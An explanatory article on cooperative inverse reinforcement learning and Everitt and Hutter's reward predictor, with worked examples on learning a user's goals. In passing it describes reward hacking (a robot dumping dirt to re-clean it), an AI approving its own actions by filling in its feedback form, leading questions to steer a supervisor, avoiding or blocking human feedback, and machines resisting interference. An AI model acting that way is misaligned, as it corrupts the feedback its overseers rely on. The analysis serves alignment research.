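# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the integrated Bayesian reward predictor

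## Why build an agent that is unsure of its reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and the integrated Bayesian reward predictor are two designs for an AI agent that starts out without knowing what its user wants. In both, the agent assigns a probability to each of many possible goals and revises those probabilities as it observes what the user does or says. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed CIRL in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game that a human and a machine play together. Everitt and Hutter proposed the reward predictor in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), a survey of the ways an agent's goals can differ from its designer's. Both works address the alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue the goals people have when these may differ from the goals they wrote down.

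### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns behaviour that earns a high score. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, introduces agents with a robot vacuum cleaner in a home of two squares, A and B. A *state* is a full description of the situation. Here it consists of the robot's position and whether each square is dirty, so there are eight states. The *actions* are to move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed, for example "if this square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other one". An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. Many papers shrink later rewards using a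 discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that a point now counts for more than a point later.

The textbook points out that a robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up in a shift, a natural choice of reward function, can maximise its reward by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Suppose we give the two-square robot a dumping action, start it on A with both squares dirty, and give it one point each time it cleans a square, over 1,000 steps. A robot that cleans A, moves over and cleans B earns 2 points, and can't earn any more without dumping. Staying on A and alternating between sucking and dumping earns 500 points, which is the most any policy can earn.

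The textbook's improved measure awards one point for each clean square at each step. If points are counted at the end of every step, the robot that cleans both squares and stops now earns 1,998 points, while the one that keeps dumping earns 500. The dumping robot had correctly maximised the measure its designer had written. In the textbook's first edition, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) had already warned of an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning to clean it up. They also noted that the designer's mistake is tempting because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

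The *intended reward* is the reward function that expresses what the human wants. Papers on CIRL write it as θ, and Everitt and Hutter write it as Ṙ. In a home of two squares, a designer can notice and close the gap between the written reward and the intended one. Russell argues in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people have very little chance of writing objectives down completely and correctly outside the laboratory. He adds that the gap becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable, because a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to acquire resources and defend itself against anyone who interferes.

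### Bayes' rule and hidden states

If the designer cannot write the intended reward down, the agent has to learn about it from evidence. Suppose square B is a study, and its owner sometimes leaves papers spread over the floor. The robot begins with a *prior*, its probabilities before any evidence: 0.7 that the owner wants the study vacuumed today and 0.3 that the owner wants it left alone. On the way out, the owner shuts the study door. Suppose that owners who want the room left alone shut the door 80% of the time, and that owners who want it vacuumed shut it 20% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

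- left alone: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- vacuumed: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- probability of "left alone" after the door shuts: 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

In symbols, P(θ | evidence) = P(evidence | θ) × P(θ) / P(evidence). The result, the *posterior*, becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. Two features of the rule matter for both proposals. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the owner does, because the rule multiplies by the prior. And the 0.8 and 0.2 are assumptions about how owners behave, so a robot with the wrong figures will draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate observation.

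A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is the standard model of an agent that must act without seeing the whole state. The textbook's robot is in this position because its sensors cover only the square it stands on. In the version that Everitt and Hutter use, each new state depends only on the previous state and the agent's action, and each state produces a *percept*, the input the agent's sensors receive. Since the agent cannot see the state, it acts on its belief, a probability distribution over states that it updates by Bayes' rule after each percept. Going to look at the other square can be worth a step, even though looking cleans nothing, because it improves the robot's later choices. The two proposals treat the intended reward as another hidden fact, like the dirt in the other square, and human behaviour as evidence about it.

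### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against naively having a robot adopt the inferred reward as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. Its objective should always be to maximise reward *for the human*, and it should use what it learns only to work out how.

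The inference needs a model of the human, and researchers mostly use one of two. The older model is the optimal expert, who always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour "demonstration by expert", meaning that the person does the task as well as possible without considering what a watching machine might learn. Lawrence Chan gives two reasons why the assumption proved untenable in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. People are not fully rational, and the set of reward functions that an algorithm considers almost certainly leaves out their true preferences.

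The usual replacement is the noisily rational chooser, also called Boltzmann-rational. Write Q(s, a; θ) for the total reward the human can expect after taking action a in state s, if θ is the intended reward. The probability that the human picks a is then

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b; θ)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to the human. Better actions are more likely than worse ones, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly value governs choice. Suppose the right choice about the study door is worth one point more to the owner than the wrong choice. The 80% figure above then corresponds to a β of about 1.39, and other values of β make the same shut door mean something quite different.

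| β | Chance that the owner makes the better choice | Probability of "left alone" after the door shuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% |
| infinite | 100% | 100% |

If the rationality parameter is zero, the robot assumes the owner chooses at random and learns nothing from the owner's choices. If it is infinite, the robot again treats the owner as an optimal expert and draws a firm conclusion about the owner's preferences from a single observation, even if the owner shut the door only to stop a draught.

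The formula treats human error as random, but much of it isn't. Someone who shuts every door out of habit will do so whatever state the study is in, and no positive value of β describes that person. Changing the formula would not remove the difficulty because, as Chan explains, any behaviour fits several accounts: the person was rationally pursuing a preference, acting from pure bias, or doing some mixture of the two. Experimental psychologists avoid this problem by arranging situations in which they can take the preference as known, for example by assuming that students in an experiment want to earn as much money as possible. A household robot can't start from a known preference. Even watching a perfect expert would not fully reveal the reward function, because many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and one that assigns zero to everything fits any behaviour.

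### Fixed, learned and uncertain rewards

A designer can give an agent a goal in three broad ways. The first is to write a fixed reward function and leave the agent to maximise it. Russell calls this the standard model, and notes that control theory, statistics and economics work in the same way. The standard model suits chess, where the rules define winning.

A second way is to learn a reward function from people and then optimise it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the main version. Users give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the agent on the model's scores. The two learning processes run side by side, so the reward model can keep changing. But at any given moment the agent maximises a single score, and it gains nothing by finding out whether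 that score is right. Separating the reward model from the agent lets developers examine what the agent is optimising apart from how well it optimises, and users need only judge results, which is often easier than producing them. Chan reports that a crude form of this approach had become the default in AI by 2022. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, object that people can be fooled into rating unhelpful actions highly, which rewards deception, and that training for highly rated single replies discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant.

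In both CIRL and the integrated Bayesian reward predictor, the agent acts while still uncertain of its reward. This uncertainty matters when more evidence about the objective may arrive, because the agent then can't validly average over the possible rewards and maximise the average. Russell grants that averaging works when nothing further can be learned.

Suppose a robot gains 1 point for vacuuming the study if the owner wants it done and loses 2 points if the owner doesn't, because the papers end up in the dust bag. Before the owner reaches the door, the robot puts the chance that the owner wants the room vacuumed at 70%, so vacuuming has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. A robot that maximises the average reward therefore starts at once. A robot that plans to learn can wait and vacuum only if the door stays open. It expects the door to stay open 80% of the time if the owner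 wants the room vacuumed and 20% of the time if the owner doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth (0.7 × 0.8) × 1 − (0.3 × 0.2) × 2 = 0.44, more than four times as much, provided that the 80% and 20% are right.

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) identifies three considerations that an agent unsure of its reward has to balance: earning reward now, learning what the true reward is, and preserving its ability to serve whichever reward turns out to be true. Cleaning the kitchen first and leaving the papers where they are would do reasonably well on all three. Planning this way takes more computation, since the agent has to consider what it might come to believe as well as what it might do.

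### From Dewey's value learner to Russell's three principles

Leike and colleagues credit the first formal treatment of the alignment problem to Daniel Dewey, and name both the CIRL paper and Everitt and Hutter's report as refinements of it. Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* starts from the complaint that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise its rewards, which is not a goal that people have. Its alternative is the *value learner*, an agent with a whole pool of candidate utility functions U, each of which scores complete histories of actions and observations. The value learner picks the action that maximises

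Σ P(h | past, action) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the outer sum runs over possible complete histories h and the inner sum over the candidates. Put in words, the agent considers each way the future might go and scores it by every candidate, giving more weight to the candidates that the history itself would make probable. The designer no longer has to write down the right utility function. The designer does have to supply P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence about it, and the formula is silent on where that rule should come from.

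Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* answers this question with three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell finds it puzzling that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, yet mostly went on treating the objective as known. The book came out three years after the CIRL paper, and Rohin Shah, who summarised it for the *Alignment Newsletter*, reads CIRL as a formal version of the principles for one human and one machine. In CIRL, the human and the machine share the human's reward, but only the human knows it, and the machine learns about it from what the human does.

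Shah agrees with the general change of outlook but doubts that the third principle is easy to put into practice, since a model that connects behaviour to preferences "sounds extremely hard to get completely right". Shah suggests that uncertainty might let people correct such a model as its mistakes come up, but is not sure that this is enough. Work on the approach continues. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, studies an assistant that interacts repeatedly with a better-informed human, and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for that setting.

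CIRL treats the human as a second player who knows the reward and can choose to teach it to the agent, and it looks for the human and agent policies that together serve the human best. The integrated Bayesian reward predictor makes the agent's estimate of the intended reward part of its single belief about the world, so the agent cannot expect to gain by feeding itself misleading evidence.

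## The paperclip and staple game: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate CIRL with a human and an agent who make office supplies. The human knows what paperclips and staples are worth and makes two items. The agent doesn't know the values, but it watches the human and then makes a much larger batch. The game has only two turns, with three choices at each, so a reader can solve it by hand. In the solution, the human sometimes makes a less valuable pair because of what the agent can learn from that choice.

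### The elements of the game

CIRL is a game in which two players act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The next state depends only on the current state and both players' actions.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the office-supply game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | the stock of paperclips and staples, and whose turn it is |
| Aᴴ | the human's actions | make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
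| Aᴿ | the agent's actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | new items join the stock and the turn passes |
| Θ | the possible values of θ, which only the human sees | any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
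| P₀ | the prior over starting states and values of θ, which both players know | no stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor | 1, so both turns count in full |

At the start of the game, the starting state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other chose and receive the same reward. The next state is then drawn according to the transition probabilities, while θ stays the same. The players act at the same time in the general game, but they take turns in the office-supply game, which ignores the agent's action on the first turn and the human's on the second.

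The human's policy chooses an action based on θ and the history of the game, while the agent's policy uses only the history. The history contains states and actions but no rewards, so the agent can't infer θ from its rewards and has to learn about it from the human's actions.

Two years before the 2016 CIRL paper, Alan Fern and colleagues studied "hidden-goal" decision problems, in which an agent helps someone whose goal it can't observe. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both groups with introducing assistance games. Fern's model treats the human as part of the environment, while CIRL treats the human as a player who may act differently because the agent is watching. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he and his coauthors meant CIRL as the simplest base case of an assistance game. He counts the off-switch game, in which an agent decides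 whether to let a human shut it down, as another example.

### Why the human teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, although the definition requires neither. The agent earns more if it knows more about θ. The human receives the same reward as the agent, including whatever the agent earns later, so the human can benefit from giving up a little reward now to leave the agent better informed.

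The same reasoning limits how much teaching there is. Researchers who study optimal teaching treat fast learning as the goal and look for the examples that produce it. In CIRL, a lesson is worth only what it adds to the reward, so information that would not change any of the agent's actions is worth nothing. For example, if an agent can only design computer chips, there is no value in teaching it about its owner's taste in music.

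Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not account for teaching, because it assumes that the human does the task efficiently. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible teaches a watching robot poorly. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make an undrinkable first cup under supervision. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the standard method in effect assumes that people do not know the robot is watching, and that most people would behave differently if they did.

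Economists study a similar relationship, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee with desires of their own. In CIRL the agent has no such desires, and differs from the human only in not knowing θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI arises entirely from this gap, since a designer who could write down the correct reward could program it in. The game rests on the strong assumption that the agent pursues the human's reward, and the remaining problem is to work out what the agent and the human should do.

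### Reducing the game to one decision-maker

The *optimal policy pair* is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward under the prior. Finding it is usually very hard when each player knows something the other does not, because each has to track what the other believes, including what the other believes about them. General algorithms for the problem take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the players share all information except θ, which only the human knows.

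Theorem 1 in the 2016 paper states that every CIRL game can be reduced to a POMDP with a single decision-maker and |S|·|Θ| hidden states. For any policy pair in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward. The proof imagines a coordinator who sees only what both players see, which excludes θ. At each step the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the human a rule covering every value of θ, such as "if θ is low, make staples; if θ is high, make paperclips". The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator sees the resulting action and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. Only θ is hidden from the coordinator, but each hidden state of the POMDP combines a world state with a value of θ, so their number is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.

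In a POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the current belief. As a corollary, there is always an optimal policy pair in which the agent's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's action depends only on the state, the true θ and the agent's belief. The human can work out the agent's belief because both players started from the same prior and have seen the same events.

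This calculation also requires knowing the human's policy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the agent's belief after an action depends on the human's whole policy as well as the action. Suppose the human makes two staples. If they would have made one of each item at θ = 0.49, this is evidence of a clear preference for staples, but if they always make whichever item is worth more, it is evidence only that θ is below a half.

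The reduction shrinks the set of hidden states, but the coordinator still has to choose among all possible rules for the human. If θ in the office-supply game could take only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 rules, and pairing each with one of the agent's three actions would give 531,441 choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the reduced problem may still be very challenging. Later algorithms avoid listing the rules, but most early work kept to small games, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as having around ten or fewer possible reward parameters.

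### Paperclips and staples

The paperclip and staple game is a case of *apprenticeship*, in which the human demonstrates during a learning phase and the agent then works alone during a deployment phase. The game is easiest to solve backwards, starting with the agent's turn.

By then the agent has seen all the evidence it will get. By Theorem 2, its best policy is the one that would be best if θ were equal to its mean under the agent's belief. This is the case in which Russell grants that averaging over possible rewards is valid. The reward is linear in θ, so the expected value of a batch is its value at the mean, m. A batch of 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), a batch of 90 paperclips is worth 90m, and 50 of each is worth 50 whatever m is. The agent should therefore make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and both if m is in between.

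In one example from the paper, the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is above 2/3. An agent that sees two staples considers every θ from 0 to 1/3 equally likely, so its mean estimate of θ is 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for 90 paperclips, so the agent makes staples.

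Next, suppose that the human is an expert demonstrator, who earns as much as possible on their own turn. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is always worth 1. The expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. At exactly 0.5 the three options are equal, and the paper has the expert make one of each. The agent's best reply to the expert is then easy to find:

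- After two staples, θ lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so the agent makes 90 staples.
- After one of each, θ must be exactly 0.5, so the agent makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 where 90 of either kind would be worth 45.
- After two paperclips, the mean is 0.75, so the agent makes 90 paperclips.

Now let the human take this reply into account. Their choice on the first turn settles what the agent makes on the second, so they are really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The human is indifferent between staples and the mixture when

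92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

Similarly, 92θ = 51 gives θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these two values the human should make one of each, though an expert would do so only at 0.5. The table shows the calculation for θ = 0.49, where staples are worth slightly more than paperclips. Russell's (2019) slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, use the same case with values in dollars.

| The human makes | Value now | The agent then makes | Value of the batch | Total |
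|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.10 on the second. The agent would have learned from an expert demonstration that staples are worth more, but not that the difference is tiny.

This example proves Theorem 3, that in some apprenticeship games the human's best reply to an agent that expects expert demonstrations is not an expert demonstration. In symbols, br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best reply to π. An agent that expects an expert will take one staple and one paperclip to mean that θ is exactly 0.5. When θ = 0.49, that inference is wrong, but it leads the agent to make the right batch. An agent that knows the human is teaching will conclude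 only that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554. The mean is still 0.5 and the agent still makes 50 of each, so neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

The theorem establishes that such games exist, but not how much teaching helps in general. In this game it helps little on average. Averaged over all values of θ, an expert and an agent that expects one earn 69.00 points between them. The teaching human and the agent earn 69.27, and they would earn 69.28 if the agent could see θ. Teaching recovers nearly all of the loss from the agent's ignorance of θ, but that loss is small because teaching changes the human's behaviour in only about 11% of cases and never adds more than 5 points.

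Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from the theorem that designers of systems that learn from demonstrations should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly, even if this means doing the task less well. They should therefore expect these users to violate the assumptions built into the system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of trouble in software.

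### A simulated teacher on a grid

The same authors also ran a navigation experiment, with a program playing the human, to test whether teaching helps in a larger problem. The world was a grid, and the reward on each square depended on its distance from several landmarks. Both players knew where the landmarks were, but only the human knew θ, which gave each landmark a weight between −1 and 1, so that some places were worth visiting and others worth avoiding. During the first half of each game, the human steered the robot from the middle of the map while the agent observed. The agent then started from a random square and steered by itself.

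The agent used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that assumes a noisily rational human. It looks for a reward under which people would, on average, visit the landmarks about as much as the demonstrator did. The experiment compared two simulated humans. The expert took the path with the most reward. The teacher took the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

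Here φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each landmark, so φ(τ)·θ is the reward along the path. The vector φ_θ is the record the agent would expect, on average, from someone whose reward was θ. The second term penalises paths whose record differs from this, and η sets how much the teacher cares about being understood. The formula only approximates the best possible lesson, which would have taken too much computation to find. On one map with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there. The agent learned where the best spot was but little else. The teacher visited both areas, and the agent inferred a reward much closer to the true one.

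The experiment tested both humans on the same 500 sampled values of θ, with 3 landmarks and with 10. The main measure was *regret*, the reward that the agent loses by following its inferred reward instead of the true one. The other measures were the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the patterns of movement that the two rewards would produce (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation (2021), gives the averages, where lower numbers are better.

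| Measure | Expert, 3 landmarks | Teacher, 3 landmarks | Expert, 10 landmarks | Teacher, 10 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence in movement | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The teacher did better on every measure. Teaching removed 98% of the regret with three landmarks and 73% with ten, although with ten the agent's estimate of the reward was only 13% closer to the truth. This is possible because an agent can be badly wrong about parts of the reward that have little effect on where it should go.

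A follow-up experiment varied how rational the agent assumed the human to be, using a parameter λ that plays the same role as β in the formula for the noisily rational chooser. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value of λ. When λ is zero, the agent learns nothing. When λ is very large, the agent expects the human to take the best path for θ. Many values of θ share the same best path, so the human cannot show the agent which of them is true. If the agent allows for some noise, suboptimal paths also carry information, and the human can use them to teach the agent about θ.

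These gains are probably larger than a person would achieve. The simulated teacher knew which algorithm the agent was running and could calculate what the agent would expect to see, but few people know that much about a robot when they demonstrate a task to it. The authors also tuned η in advance.

### What the game assumes about the human

CIRL makes strong assumptions about the human. The human knows θ from the start, and θ never changes. The human and the agent have the same prior and see the same state of the world. They must also agree on a joint policy, and the human must carry out their part of it without mistakes.

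In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that the human knows θ. Someone reorganising a desk may try several layouts before finding one they like, and a robot that assumes they prefer the first layout will learn the wrong thing. The paper models this with a bandit, a set of slot-machine arms whose average payouts nobody knows at first. In each round, the human suggests an arm and the agent decides which arm to pull. The human then sees the payout, while the agent sees only the suggestions.

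If the human already knows the best arm and only occasionally suggests another by mistake, the agent can pull whichever arm the human has suggested most often. The random mistakes average out, and the agent's expected total loss stays finite however long they play. The same agent can fail permanently when the human is still learning. Suppose the human always suggests the arm that has paid best so far. After a few unlucky payouts from the better arm, the human may keep suggesting the worse one, in which case the agent keeps pulling it and neither discovers the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability in some bandits. An agent that allows for the human's learning can avoid this by pulling every arm from time to time, less and less often, so that the human sees what each one pays. This works as long as the human suggests the arm with the best record more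 often than any other.

Whether θ can be treated as fixed, or as known to the person, depends on what it stands for. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that θ could represent what a person would want overall, roughly what moral philosophers call welfare. It might then be reasonable to treat θ as fixed, but not to assume that the person can see it. The link between θ and their behaviour could also be extremely complicated. If θ is closer to how someone feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behaviour are more reasonable, but assuming that θ stays fixed is, he said, "just wrong".

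Treating changeable preferences as fixed also creates a risk of manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that this assumption can implicitly reward an AI system for changing what its users want, in ways they may not truly want. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each either tends towards undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. The paper concludes that a straightforward solution may not exist.

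In CIRL, the agent learns from the shared prior, and the human uses it to work out what the agent currently believes, which the human must know to choose the right lesson. Hadfield-Menell suggested on AXRP that the maker of a mass-market product could fit the prior to data about its users, while someone analysing worst cases should make it as broad as possible. He was more concerned about which reward functions the prior covers at all. His example was Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. In the office-supply game, if the human cares about wasted wire, no value of θ can represent that preference, so no amount of evidence will lead the agent to consider it.

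The human also has to see the whole state and everything the agent does. Otherwise, the human could not track the agent's belief or judge the quality of its work.

### Agreeing on a joint policy

The coordinator in Theorem 1 gives both players their policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this means programming both actors to follow a set policy, which is "clearly infeasible in reality", although they think the result might help train people to be better teachers. They also say that computing an optimal pair is not the same as solving a CIRL game, and they leave how two independent players could reach compatible policies to future work.

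The office-supply game shows that two policies can each be a best reply to the other and still earn less than the best pair. Suppose the human uses a reversed code, making two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips. If the agent knows the code, neither player has a reason to change. A human who wanted staples and switched to making staples would get 90 paperclips, and an agent that read paperclips as a request for paperclips would make the wrong batch. Yet this pair earns only 68.28 on average, while the teaching pair earns 69.27. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell proves the general point with a different game.

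The result is much worse if the players use different codes. Suppose the human values only staples, so that θ = 0. The human makes two paperclips, meaning "staples", and an agent that reads them in the ordinary way makes 90 more paperclips. The total value is 0, when 92 was possible. In this game, the ordinary code at least has the advantage that the human gives up less value by using it. Hadfield-Menell describes games in which neither code has such an advantage. Suppose the human can demonstrate either of two equally good routes across ground without lava. The players could use the choice of route to signal whether the agent should enter any lava it meets later. Either route could mean "enter", and both codes are optimal, but an agent that assumes the wrong one does the opposite of what the human wants.

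Hadfield-Menell described the choice on AXRP as a tension between robustness and information. An agent that learns by watching someone do a task assumes that people can more or less do what they want, and that they are less likely to make a mistake the worse the consequences would be for them. In theory this limits how badly the agent can perform. An arbitrary code can carry far more information, but if the two sides read it differently, there is no limit on how badly the agent can perform. He therefore said that equilibria in CIRL should be analysed "carefully". He thinks they are most useful for finding the limits of communication. If the agent would still be ignorant of part of θ under the best possible pair of policies, the person and the agent need more interaction before anyone deploys the agent.

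In 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied the coordination problem in a version where the human and agent play the same one-step game over many rounds. In each round, the human sees the current θ and acts, the agent sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. θ may change between rounds, but its sequence is fixed in advance, so the agent cannot influence it. The human uses past values of θ to compute a good joint plan, follows the human half, and rarely changes the plan. The agent learns by trial and error which response to each human action yields the highest reward, and adapts when the human's plan changes.

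Over time the two players earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. Convergence is slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the guaranteed limit on the remaining shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code the human can use to announce a new plan.

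This removes the need to agree on a complete joint policy in advance, but it adds other assumptions. The agent sees the reward after every round, which a CIRL agent does not. The proofs also assume that the human follows a prescribed learning algorithm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions with a fixed θ, the situation the 2016 definition describes, among the extensions still to be worked out.

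## The leading question: the integrated Bayesian reward predictor

An agent that learns its reward from a person can also influence what that person tells it. Everitt and Hutter describe a robot that can make paperclips more easily than pencils. The robot asks its supervisor a "suggestive question", worded so that the answer is very likely to be "paperclips", and its reward predictor treats the answer as evidence that the supervisor wants paperclips. They add that a more intelligent predictor would have taken into account that only one answer was plausible, whatever the supervisor wanted. The integrated Bayesian reward predictor is designed to do this, so that the agent has nothing to gain from asking a leading question.

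The 2018 report gives no numbers for this case, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the robot has time to make either 10 paperclips or 6 pencils. The human values only one kind of item, at one point each, and the robot initially thinks either kind is equally likely. Before it starts work, it can ask either an honest question, which the human answers truthfully, or the leading question, which the human always answers with "paperclips".

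If the robot asks the honest question and makes what the human wants, the human receives either 10 or 6 points, an average of 8. If it asks the leading question and makes paperclips, the human receives either 10 or 0 points, an average of 5. Which question the robot prefers depends on how it turns feedback into rewards.

### Feedback and simulated futures

Everitt and Hutter add a human to the POMDP that models the agent's surroundings. The human, who has their own view of the state, sends feedback, called data. The data may be an answer, a demonstration, a preference between two outcomes or even a story. A *reward predictor* learns from the data and assigns a reward to any history of actions and observations. CIRL fits this model, with the human's actions as the data. So does the reward modelling that Leike and colleagues describe.

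Engineers usually find it convenient to make the predictor a separate module, perhaps with its own neural network, because it can then work with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. Everitt and Hutter warn that this can lead the agent to try to outsmart the predictor. The agent's advantage may grow over time, since self-improvement is likely to increase its own intelligence but not the predictor's.

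An agent that simply maximises the reward signal could take the cruder route of replacing the predictor with one that always outputs the maximum. The report's solution is *simulation optimisation*, in which the agent simulates the future each policy would lead to and scores it with its current reward function. A plan to replace the predictor then earns no extra points, because the replacement isn't used to score the plan.

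Feedback is harder to protect. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI that runs a city learns what the residents want through a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself and soon approves all of its own actions, including filling in the form. This is data corruption, which means the agent's actions have changed the feedback so that it no longer reflects the intended reward. A simulated future can also contain corrupted feedback, and the designer has to decide how the reward function should treat it.

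### Stationary, dynamic and counterfactual rewards

Everitt and Hutter compare three reward functions, which differ in the data that the predictor learns from before it scores a simulated future.

| Reward function | Data the predictor learns from | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Only the data the agent has already received | The agent may try to prevent new data from changing its reward function |
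| Dynamic | The data already received and the data in the simulated future | The agent may plan to corrupt the data |
| Counterfactual | The data the agent would have received under a fixed default policy | The agent can learn only what the default policy would have revealed |

The stationary function gives the agent no reason to mislead the predictor, because future data do not affect the score. But the reward function changes when the data arrive, so the agent's earlier plan may no longer be best. The report compares this to someone who keeps making dentist's appointments and cancelling them on the day. At even odds, the stationary function values the robot's paperclips at 5 and its pencils at 3. Suppose the robot foresees that an honest answer will change its reward function, and therefore what it makes. By its present reward function, asking is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, while making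 paperclips without asking is worth 5, so the robot avoids the question. A more powerful agent could avoid new data by incapacitating the people who supply them.

An agent can instead plan as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. It then has no motive to block new data, but it also has no motive to seek new data, and it doesn't use what it could predict about that data. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but whose reward predictor hasn't learned this yet. The agent still steals, and stops only when someone notices and corrects it.

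With the dynamic function, the agent plans for what it will learn. Its plans stay consistent, and it has no reason to prevent learning. But it can choose the data from which it learns. Suppose the predictor naively takes every answer as true. The leading question guarantees the answer "paperclips", after which the predictor assigns 10 points to 10 paperclips. The honest question leads to either 10 or 6 points, an average of 8, so the agent asks the leading question.

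The counterfactual function relies on a second simulation, in which the agent follows a default policy that it does not optimise. If the default is to ask the honest question, the robot's reward depends on how the human would have answered. Asking the honest question reveals that answer and is worth 8. The leading question reveals nothing and is worth 5, even though the predictor is still naive. If the default is to ask nothing, however, no answer can change the robot's reward function, so no question is worth asking. The agent cannot request the information it needs unless the default policy would have come across it. The second simulation also takes extra computation, in principle at every step.

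### A lookup table that rewards false entries

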